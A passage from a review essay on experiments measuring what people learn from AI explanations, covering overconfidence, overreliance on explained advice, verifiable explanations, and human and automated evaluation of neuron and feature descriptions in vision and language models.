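The test had eight questions. Six asked for the predicted risk within one of five ranges, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Random guessing would have produced 1.86 correct answers on average. People with a moderator got 2.85 and people online got 2.66, so both groups had learned a little. The online group was more confident than the moderated group, even though its guesses were further from the model's predictions. The online group had spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with almost ten minutes for the moderated group.

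Only the moderated group behaved like Rozenblit and Keil's participants, who rated their understanding lower after trying to explain what they knew. The online group's ratings hardly changed until the interface showed participants how many questions they had got wrong. Anyone might lower their rating after a poor score on a hard test, so this later drop is weaker evidence of the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues suggest that explaining something helps people find the gaps in their understanding only if they are willing to put in the effort.

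It is also unclear how much of the overestimate came from the explanations. Online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any shading, and the explanations added 0.42. Nobody took the prediction test without explanations, so we can't tell whether accuracy improved by a similar amount. The study shows that people who explored the interface overestimated their understanding of the model, but they may have done so even without the explanations.

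### Explanations with almost no content

If explanations make people feel that they understand, an explanation that contains no information might do the same. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this with a mock nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They took the idea from an older experiment in which a stranger asked to go first at a library copying machine. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if the stranger gave no reason, 94% if the stranger gave a real reason, and 93% if the stranger said only that he or she had to make copies.

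Thirty people with a background in IT used the app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten saw explanations that mentioned calorie needs, body mass index and how certain the system was. Afterwards, two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data and reached its results, compared with eight of the ten with empty explanations and six of the ten with informative ones.

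The app also recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The empty explanations did include a claim here, that the recommended meal would give people the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. That claim may have persuaded some of them, whether or not they felt they understood the app.

With only ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues described the results without testing for significance. They also did not measure accuracy, and participants had little to understand correctly because the recommendations were simulated. Even the informative explanations described calculations that the prototype did not perform. The study is therefore evidence only about participants' feeling of understanding. For later experiments, the researchers recommended including a group that sees empty explanations, which would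 work like a sham interface.

Bad explanations can make people trust a model less. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. People may be harder to sway when they can compare an explanation with the picture or song in front of them. In a meal-planning app, users have little else to go on and may not notice that an explanation is empty.

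### Longer answers from language models

Language models write explanations so fluently that people may judge an answer by the writing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then state the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and the newer GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

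The researchers compared people's confidence with the model's. Before a language model produces an answer, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it chooses serves as its confidence. Users do not normally see this number.

To compare confidence with accuracy, Steyvers and colleagues used the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted judgements into bins Bₘ by stated confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

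ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) · |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

The error was much larger for people than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, people were mostly overconfident. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 50%. People who expected a language model to be right most of the time would have looked overconfident on these questions.

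People were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC measures this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The models' own confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60.

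A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only the answer and the model's stated confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident after a short explanation than after no reasons, and most confident after a long one. But long explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the analysis found moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

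The experiment also varied the wording. Some explanations began with "I am not sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. People's confidence followed these phrases closely. The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by reanalysing only the judgements in which the two happened to match. In those judgements, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

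Participants' own answers did not improve. Knowing that a model is probably wrong is of limited use to someone who cannot work out the right answer. After judging the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, participants had to choose their own, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

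### More information and slightly less confidence

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, found a different pattern with an image classifier that labeled photographs as related to baseball or not. They asked 149 people to predict its output for 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. After each prediction, people learned the classifier's actual output. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the four photographs closest to the one in question, as measured by the classifier's features.

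| Correct predictions out of 20 | Photograph only | With similar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First block (same display for both groups) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second block | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third block | 12.8 | 14.3 |

Over the last two blocks, people who saw the similar photographs rated their confidence at 4.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.89 for people who did not. Those who saw the photographs were also more accurate at any given level of confidence. This is evidence against the idea that any extra information about a model makes people overconfident.

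Confidence dropped by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The significance test overstates the evidence for this drop because it treated almost 6,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave 40. It is safer to conclude that accuracy rose without an increase in confidence.

The gain in accuracy was modest. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in each block, so a person who assumed it never made mistakes would have scored 14. Only the group shown similar photographs beat that score, and only in the last block. Seeing similar photographs also did not clearly help people recognize which of their predictions were correct. In both groups, the odds of being right rose by only about 13% with each extra point of confidence.

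Glasgow and colleagues also asked participants whether each picture really was about baseball, and the similar photographs made their answers less accurate. Participants who saw those photographs were right 98.9% of the time in the first block, before the photographs appeared, and 92.4% of the time in the second. The other group stayed at about 98%. People who learned to predict the classifier seem to have adopted some of its mistakes.

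Feedback may explain why people in this experiment were not overconfident, since they learned after every trial whether they had been right. In the loan study, ratings of understanding stayed high throughout the test and fell only when people saw their results, and the GPT-4 study's procedure did not include feedback. But feedback cannot explain the difference between the two baseball groups, since both received it. The display is a likelier reason for that difference. Glasgow and colleagues had chosen pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other category, so people might see a baseball photograph above several pictures of other sports, which was a visible sign that the classifier might go wrong.

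People also became less confident when a language model wrote that it was not sure. They seem to respond to signs of doubt in an interface, and they are most likely to be overconfident when an explanation sounds complete but does not address the question they have to answer. GPT-4's self-explanations fit that description because it was instructed to end each one with a plain yes or no, and the explanations often did not mention the condition that the follow-up question changed.

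## Experiments on decisions made with an explained model

In many experiments, participants make a decision with a model's advice, much as a loan officer might see a model's estimate of risk before deciding whether to lend. Some participants also see an explanation, and researchers score the decisions. Adding an explanation usually did little to improve decisions. In some experiments, explanations made people follow the model more often whether it was right or wrong. Explanations helped most clearly when they let people check the model's answer for themselves.

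### What a decision score measures

The standard design has three groups. One decides without the model's advice, one sees the advice, and one sees the advice with an explanation. Only the difference between the last two groups measures the effect of the explanation.

In a yes-or-no task, a person who rejects the model's answer gives the opposite one, and so is right whenever the model is wrong. This gives a simple formula for joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct:

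joint accuracy = *p* · *r* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *w*)

Here *p* is the share of cases in which the model is right, *r* is the share of right advice that people accept, and *w*, or overreliance, is the share of wrong advice that they accept.

Suppose a model is right in 75 of 100 cases, and people accept 70% of its advice whether it is right or wrong. They correctly accept 52.5 answers and correctly reject 7.5, so joint accuracy is 60%. If a persuasive explanation raises acceptance to 85% for both right and wrong advice, joint accuracy rises to 67.5%, although people are no better at telling good advice from bad. Accepting everything would raise it further, to 75%.

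| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 70% | 85% | 50% |
| Joint accuracy | 60% | 67.5% | 65% |

In the last column, people have learned to spot some of the model's mistakes, yet their joint accuracy is lower than with the persuasive explanation. Judging by joint accuracy alone would therefore wrongly rank the persuasive explanation higher. Researchers need to report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

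Even then, decisions test understanding of the model only indirectly, because they also depend on what people know about the task. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two people who sort images into 1,000 categories with help from a model that is right 10% of the time. Both always know whether the model is right, and they answer for themselves when it is wrong. If one is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, they will score 82% and 55% with the model's help, although they are equally good at judging its advice.

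One weakness of overreliance as a measure is that it can depend on the outcome even when the person's behavior is the same. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical details, for whom a model makes the same prediction. One repays and the other defaults, so an officer who follows the model both times has relied on it correctly once and overrelied on it once. They prefer to ask whether the officer had reason to expect the model to do better than the officer would alone.

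### Explanations added to advice

Some early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, explanations raised people's accuracy at spotting deceptive reviews. People working alone were right 51% of the time, and the model was right 87% of the time. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, re-examined the results and noted that people had accepted more of the model's answers, right or wrong, which helped only because the model was usually right, as in the worked example.

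Zhang and colleagues therefore chose a task on which people's accuracy was closer to the model's. Participants read census details about a person and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw the model's prediction and chose whether to keep their own. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. The researchers wanted to know whether participants would switch to the model's answer more often when it was more likely to be right. They called this trust calibration.

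One group saw the model's confidence, phrased as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people. This group switched more often when the confidence was high. Another group saw a SHAP chart, whose bars showed how much each detail had raised or lowered the prediction. This group switched about equally often at every level of confidence, as did a group that saw only the prediction.

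Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the other two groups were just as small, and the experiment still detected an effect from the confidence scores. The charts were probably much less helpful than the scores for judging individual predictions.

The charts did contain clues to the model's confidence, since the bars in the two directions nearly cancelled out when the model was unsure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people checked whether the largest bar made sense instead of adding up the bars. Being married was often the main reason for predicting a high income, and it looked equally sensible whether or not the model was confident.

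Neither the charts nor the confidence scores clearly improved the final decisions. The model's confidence was lowest for people whose incomes participants also found hard to guess, so participants who rightly doubted the model had no better answer. They had still learned from the confidence scores when to doubt it, which measuring only their decisions would not have shown.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran a larger experiment with 300 people. Half predicted incomes with a neural network that was right about 84% of the time. The others predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, using a model that was right about 69% of the time. The explanations were Anchor rules, which Hase and Bansal had also tested on film reviews.

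On the income task, people who saw the model's advice did better than people who decided alone, whether or not the advice came with an explanation. Adding an explanation to the advice made no significant difference. Without the group that saw only advice, the explanations would have appeared to cause the whole improvement. On the reoffending task, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

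Participants accepted correct advice more often than wrong advice, so they had some sense of when the model was mistaken, but explanations did not improve it. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw advice were more accurate than the model, and four of those 14 saw explanations. The study was sized to detect a medium effect, so it could have missed a small benefit from explanations.

Explanations did not significantly increase these participants' confidence either. People who saw only the advice were slightly surer of their decisions than people who decided alone, but those who also saw explanations were not significantly surer than either group. This result differs from that of the GPT-4 study, perhaps because these participants received feedback after every decision. They also rated their confidence in their own decisions, not in predictions of the model.

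### When people and the model are equally good

If a model is much better than its users, they can do well by always following it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed eight earlier results in which explanations had seemed to help, but in every case the model would have done better alone. They set up three tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

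The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 took part in each condition after screening. In two of the three tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The model was a version of RoBERTa, a language model from before the chatbot era, which the researchers had trained for each kind of task. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. People earned an extra bonus on the reviews only if they got more than 90% right, so they could not earn it just by copying the model.

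Everyone who saw the model's advice also saw its confidence. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time with advice and confidence, which was also better than the model alone. When the words behind the model's answer were also highlighted, accuracy was 88%. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over advice and confidence alone in any of the tasks, even when an expert had chosen the words to highlight.

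The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations helped people catch the model's mistakes. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that spotting them taught people to rely on the model less.

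The logic questions are weaker evidence about interpretability interfaces. The researchers could not generate usable explanations automatically, so one of them wrote a short argument for each possible answer, drawing on a test preparation book for the correct ones. When the model was wrong, participants read a carefully written argument for the wrong answer. The arguments contained no information about how the model had reached its answers, so the questions tested how people respond to a good argument.

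Bansal and colleagues also tried a display that added an explanation for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. People agreed with the model less often on those questions, as intended, but overall accuracy did not improve. As in the census experiment, to do better by disagreeing with the model, people also had to know the right answer.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments from the wider literature. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference in Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* that corrects for small samples, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

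*AutoAnalysis* (2026) extends this work with AI agents that search for new experiments, extract the results and update the average. In October 2026 the estimate was −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the lower estimate does not show that human-AI combinations have become worse. Both averages compare people using AI with the better of the person or the AI alone, so they do not isolate the effect of explanations. They do show that people often fail to get the full benefit of a model's advice, the problem explanations are supposed to solve.

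### Predicting a model and deciding with it

An explanation that does well in a prediction test may do less well when people make real decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both prediction and decision-making in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgments of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time.

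The simulated AI gave two kinds of explanation: one showed four other plates that it classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognized. In the prediction task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the decision task, another 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them saw advice with both kinds of explanation.

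| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Prediction task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preferred explanation changed with the task, and so did the one that people trusted more. In the decision task, most people preferred the ingredient lists, although they accepted 52% of the wrong advice with those lists and 37% with the similar plates. A designer relying on ratings from that task would have picked the display that led to more overreliance, while accuracy in the prediction task would have given no reason to choose either display.

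Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from effort. People found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding. They had to study the lists to predict the AI's answer, but they could make their own decision without doing so. In a small follow-up, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations. The researchers did not measure attention directly, so this account is plausible but unproven.

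The experiment is also one of the few in which explanations improved decisions overall. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with advice only and 74% with advice and explanations, which was still no better than the AI alone. Only 19 people saw advice without explanations, and the significance test had the same weakness as the one in the baseball experiment, since it treated each person's 24 answers as independent. But the researchers got the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

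### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

If people ignore explanations because they take too much effort, explanations that are easier to use should reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes. They reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of solving the problem themselves or trusting the AI, so an explanation that takes as long to read as the problem takes to solve gives them little reason to check.

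Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, roughly as often as people were in pilot tests. For some participants, it also highlighted the path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Following a highlighted line in those mazes was far easier than searching for the way out.

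The second study presented the same path as a list of written steps, such as "left, up, right". People who read these directions accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. The words and the highlighting showed the same route, so the difference in their effects must come from how hard each was to use. This is good evidence that the way an explanation is presented can determine whether it helps.

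In a third, exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, though each saw only about three wrong suggestions. In a fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Overreliance in online experiments may therefore be partly due to small rewards for correct answers.

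Fok and Weld argue more generally from results like these that an explanation improves individual decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. They compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, since following a highlighted path is enough to show that an exit can be reached. The path would not show that this exit is the nearest one. They predict that people would need to see the shortest path to every exit to verify that.

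Feature attribution rarely allows this kind of check. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that begins with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A model wrongly labels the review positive, and the explanation highlights the praise. The highlighting may be faithful to the model, but it makes the mistake look reasonable. An explanation can also give a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead people to reject the answer.

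Researchers sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer, and by whether people working with the model did better than people alone and the model alone.

| | Did better than either alone | Did better, but explanation may not be why | Did not do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The pattern fits their argument almost perfectly, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known. The two rows also contain different tasks. The five successes come from a maze and several kinds of question answering, while many of the failures involve predicting outcomes such as income or reoffending, which nobody can verify in advance. A stronger test would keep the task the same and vary only how easily people can check the explanation, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did. However,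 their simulated explanations contained a visible flaw whenever the AI was wrong, and a real model's mistakes are often harder to see.

The distinction also applies to language models. If a model says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, a reader can quickly check the claim. A self-explanation may offer only more claims the reader cannot check. This could help explain why, in the 2026 study described earlier, people became worse at spotting a language model's wrong answers as its explanations became more convincing.

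An explanation can help someone make a decision without teaching them anything about the model. If the path shown through a maze crosses a wall, a person knows that the suggested exit is unproven, but not why the AI chose it. Fok and Weld accept this. They argue that an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters less than whether it lets people check the answer, but only for single decisions. An engineer who wants to know whether a model will fail on new cases cannot find out by checking one answer at a time, and needs an explanation that describes what the model computes.

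## Tests of what people learn about single neurons and features

Descriptions of neurons and features are meant to explain what activates a single unit inside a model. Experiments can test whether people who have studied a unit can predict which new inputs will activate it. In the easiest tests, people who saw example photographs picked the right image about 80 to 90% of the time. They did much worse when the test images activated the unit slightly less strongly. The pattern people saw in a language model's neuron also depended on where the example sentences came from. Language models now write and score most of these descriptions, so recent work contains little direct evidence about what human readers learn.

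### The two-choice test

In a two-choice test, a person sees images or texts meant to characterize a unit, then picks which of two new items activates it more. Guessing is right half the time. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used this test to compare two ways of showing what a unit in an image classifier responds to. One was feature visualization, in which a program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make the unit as active as possible. The other, which the researchers intended as a baseline, was showing the photographs that activate the unit most.

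The classifier was Inception V1, a network from the mid-2010s. In the first experiment, ten people saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images, but did little better than chance with no references. On the trials they got right, they were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In the GPT-4 study, by contrast, the display that made people more confident did not make them clearly more accurate.

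In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, and people scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. When they saw only one reference image, as in many publications, they scored 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image. People familiar with this kind of network did not do significantly better than others, though the group could have been too small to detect a modest difference. People also did not do significantly better on units that researchers had picked out as especially easy to interpret.

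The test measures whether people can predict a unit's response. They could do this by matching the overall colour or texture of the reference images, without being able to say what the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues later looked at the images for individual units and were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly. Participants also disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret.

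One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. The researchers reply that people mainly need to understand how a unit responds to natural images, since those are what a classifier is used on. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for this purpose, but synthetic images could still be useful for other tasks, such as comparing two networks.

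### Covering part of an image

Supporters of synthetic images believed that these images isolate what causes a unit to respond. Photographs of dogs usually show the eyes and the face together, so a viewer can't easily tell which one the unit responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this belief in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with a counterfactual question about the same classifier.

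The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different part. One patch covered the spot where it reduced the activation most, and the other covered the spot where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly. The study included 323 people online and two of the researchers. In the main test, 50 online participants saw each kind of reference.

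| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for one key patch | 66–67% |

Synthetic images helped, but no more than the alternatives. People with no references scored above 50% because they could make a sensible guess about which part of a photograph matters. Someone who knew nothing about the unit could have scored 63% by always picking the copy in which the main object remained most visible. The displays therefore raised scores by about seven points, compared with at least 20 points in both experiments of the earlier test, assuming a baseline of about 50% there.

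The two researchers who had designed the task did only one to six points better than the participants, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the small gain. The question may have been too hard for some units. All patches had the same size and shape, so a patch might not have covered the important part precisely. For some photographs, the two copies activated the unit to a similar degree, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger.

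### Larger models and weaker activations

Larger networks might be easier to interpret because they have more units, so each unit can have a narrower job. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this by giving more than 1,900 people online the original two-choice task on 767 units from nine image models. The smallest model, Inception V1, had 6.8 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest had 89 million. The training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images.

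People scored about 80% for all nine models when they had photographs as references. Neither a larger model nor more training data made the units easier to predict, and people did slightly worse on the newest designs than on Inception V1. Synthetic images were again less helpful than photographs for every model. The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so a benefit at much greater scale is still possible. But the models' accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, so the results are good evidence that units don't become clearer as a classifier becomes more accurate.

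The 80% also came from the easiest possible test, in which the two new photographs were those that activated the unit most and least in a very large collection. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores fell sharply when the reference images were photographs and came close to chance when they were synthetic. Scores fell further with test photographs from lower percentiles. Units that were easy to predict with the most extreme photographs were not reliably easy to predict with less extreme ones.

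The references showed only the images that activated a unit most strongly, so this comparison would be unfair if the unit responded to something different at lower activations. The researchers looked for separate clusters in the units' activations and found one smooth distribution. This makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out, because two causes can produce overlapping levels of activation. In either case, people who had seen only the strongest examples knew little about how the unit responded to less extreme images.

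### One neuron, several patterns

The choice of examples matters for language models too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. For each neuron, they listed the sentences that activated it most and looked for a common pattern.

Neuron 221 seemed to respond to a different clear pattern in each of three text collections. In questions from the website Quora, its top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they gave the dates of events, such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. A person who saw only one of these lists would have formed a clear belief about the neuron that the other lists contradicted.

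To find out how common this was, the researchers read sets of ten sentences without knowing how a program had chosen them. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, and others contained those for a random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons. The rest contained random sentences as a control. Two people read each set.

| How the program chose the sentences | Sets | Both readers saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
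|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

At least one reader saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, so people can easily find a theme where none exists. Both readers usually saw a pattern in the neurons' sentences, so those patterns were not just imagined. But the readers saw patterns just as often for random directions, so a clear pattern in the top examples is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role in the model.

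Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections of text. They attribute this to BERT's internal arrangement of sentences, in which similar sentences sit close together and each collection occupies its own region. The top sentences in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours that resemble each other, and these neighbours will differ between collections. The readers were another source of error, since one found an average of 1.6 patterns per set and another found 0.56.

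The researchers recommend checking a neuron on several collections of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that using a large mixed collection, or focusing on neurons that help predict one particular next word, may reduce the problem. It says the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

### Precision and recall of a belief

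A person can be wrong about a unit by predicting activity where there is none or by missing activity that occurs. Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 snippets of text through a model, and one neuron is active on 200 of them, including 50 of the 100 snippets that mention dogs.

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions dogs | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Does not mention dogs | 150 | 9,750 | 9,900 |
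| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

If the ten snippets that activate a neuron most strongly all mention dogs, someone who sees only those will probably conclude that it is a "dog neuron". This belief predicts that the neuron will be active on any snippet that mentions dogs. The belief's precision is the share of such snippets that activate the neuron, and its recall is the share of the neuron's activity that occurs on them.

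precision = 50 / 100 = 50%

recall = 50 / 200 = 25%

The belief is partly true, because the neuron is active on half of the snippets about dogs, compared with 2% of all snippets. But when the viewer predicts that the neuron will be active, they will be wrong half the time, and three-quarters of the neuron's activity is on snippets that aren't about dogs.

Overall accuracy would hide both problems. The belief is right about 9,800 of the 10,000 snippets, or 98%, because the neuron is inactive on most snippets and most snippets don't mention dogs. Someone who believed the neuron was never active would also be right 98% of the time.

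A two-choice test can also hide the problems. If the test always pairs one of the top ten snippets with an inactive one that doesn't mention dogs, the viewer will get every question right. If it instead pairs a random active snippet with a random inactive one, the active snippet will mention a dog in a quarter of the pairs, and the viewer will nearly always get those right. In most of the other pairs, neither snippet mentions a dog and the viewer has to guess, so the expected score is about 62%. People who have learned only what the strongest examples have in common would be expected to show a drop like the one in the 2023 image study.

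### Language models as writers and judges

Human tests become expensive when a model has many units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception V1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Language models contain far more units, which is why researchers turned to automated methods, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

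Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. The method has three steps:

- A language model reads texts with the neuron's activations marked and writes a short description of what they have in common.
- A language model that sees only the description predicts how active the neuron will be on other texts.
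- A program compares the predictions with the real activations to give the description a score.

The second step is a simulatability test of a single neuron, with a language model in place of the human participant.

Human contractors also wrote and evaluated descriptions, so the researchers could compare human and automated results. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that most of the automated descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than those written by humans. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a research summary, the average score in one layer was only 0.147. Human evaluation also showed that language models were worse than people at predicting activations from a description. A low score could therefore mean that the description was bad or that the model's predictions from a good description were poor.

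*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same GPT-4 descriptions more strictly. It treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others, which requires both high precision and high recall. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the descriptions implied.

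Later systems were cheaper and appeared to match human writers. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their research organisation, Transluce, uses the descriptions in a tool for browsing and steering the model. The researchers report that their descriptions are similar in quality to a human expert's, but they compared them using automated metrics. The comparison does not show that a person would learn as much from their descriptions as from the expert's.

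EleutherAI, another research group, likewise found that language models and people gave similar explanations of features. It estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### What a high score can miss

In current work, the units are often features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. To score a feature, a language model writes a description and predicts which of a set of new texts activate it. The score that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* is the share of these yes-or-no predictions that are right:

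score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

Here M is the number of texts, yₘ indicates whether the feature is active on text *m*, and ŷₘ is the language model's prediction. The term in brackets is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. This accuracy depends on the share of texts on which the feature is active. The "dog neuron" belief would score 98% on the full set of 10,000 snippets, but only about 62% on a set where the feature was active on half the snippets.

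A good score can also hide gaps in a feature's activity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature, asked for ten similar texts, and measured the share of new texts that activated it, which they call the feature's sensitivity. If the new texts were about dogs, sensitivity would correspond to the precision of the viewer's belief in the example above (50 out of 100).

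Of 1,347 features with automated scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. These 82 features looked clear from their examples but stayed inactive on at least half of the similar texts. The percentage may be different for the features the researchers left out. They had already removed almost 80% of the features they sampled, mostly because the features were too rare or did not respond to shortened texts.

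GPT-4.1-mini might have written texts that did not match the intended feature, so the researchers had human annotators check them. Each annotator saw several real examples of a feature and one new text, without knowing where the new text came from.

| Source of the new text | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
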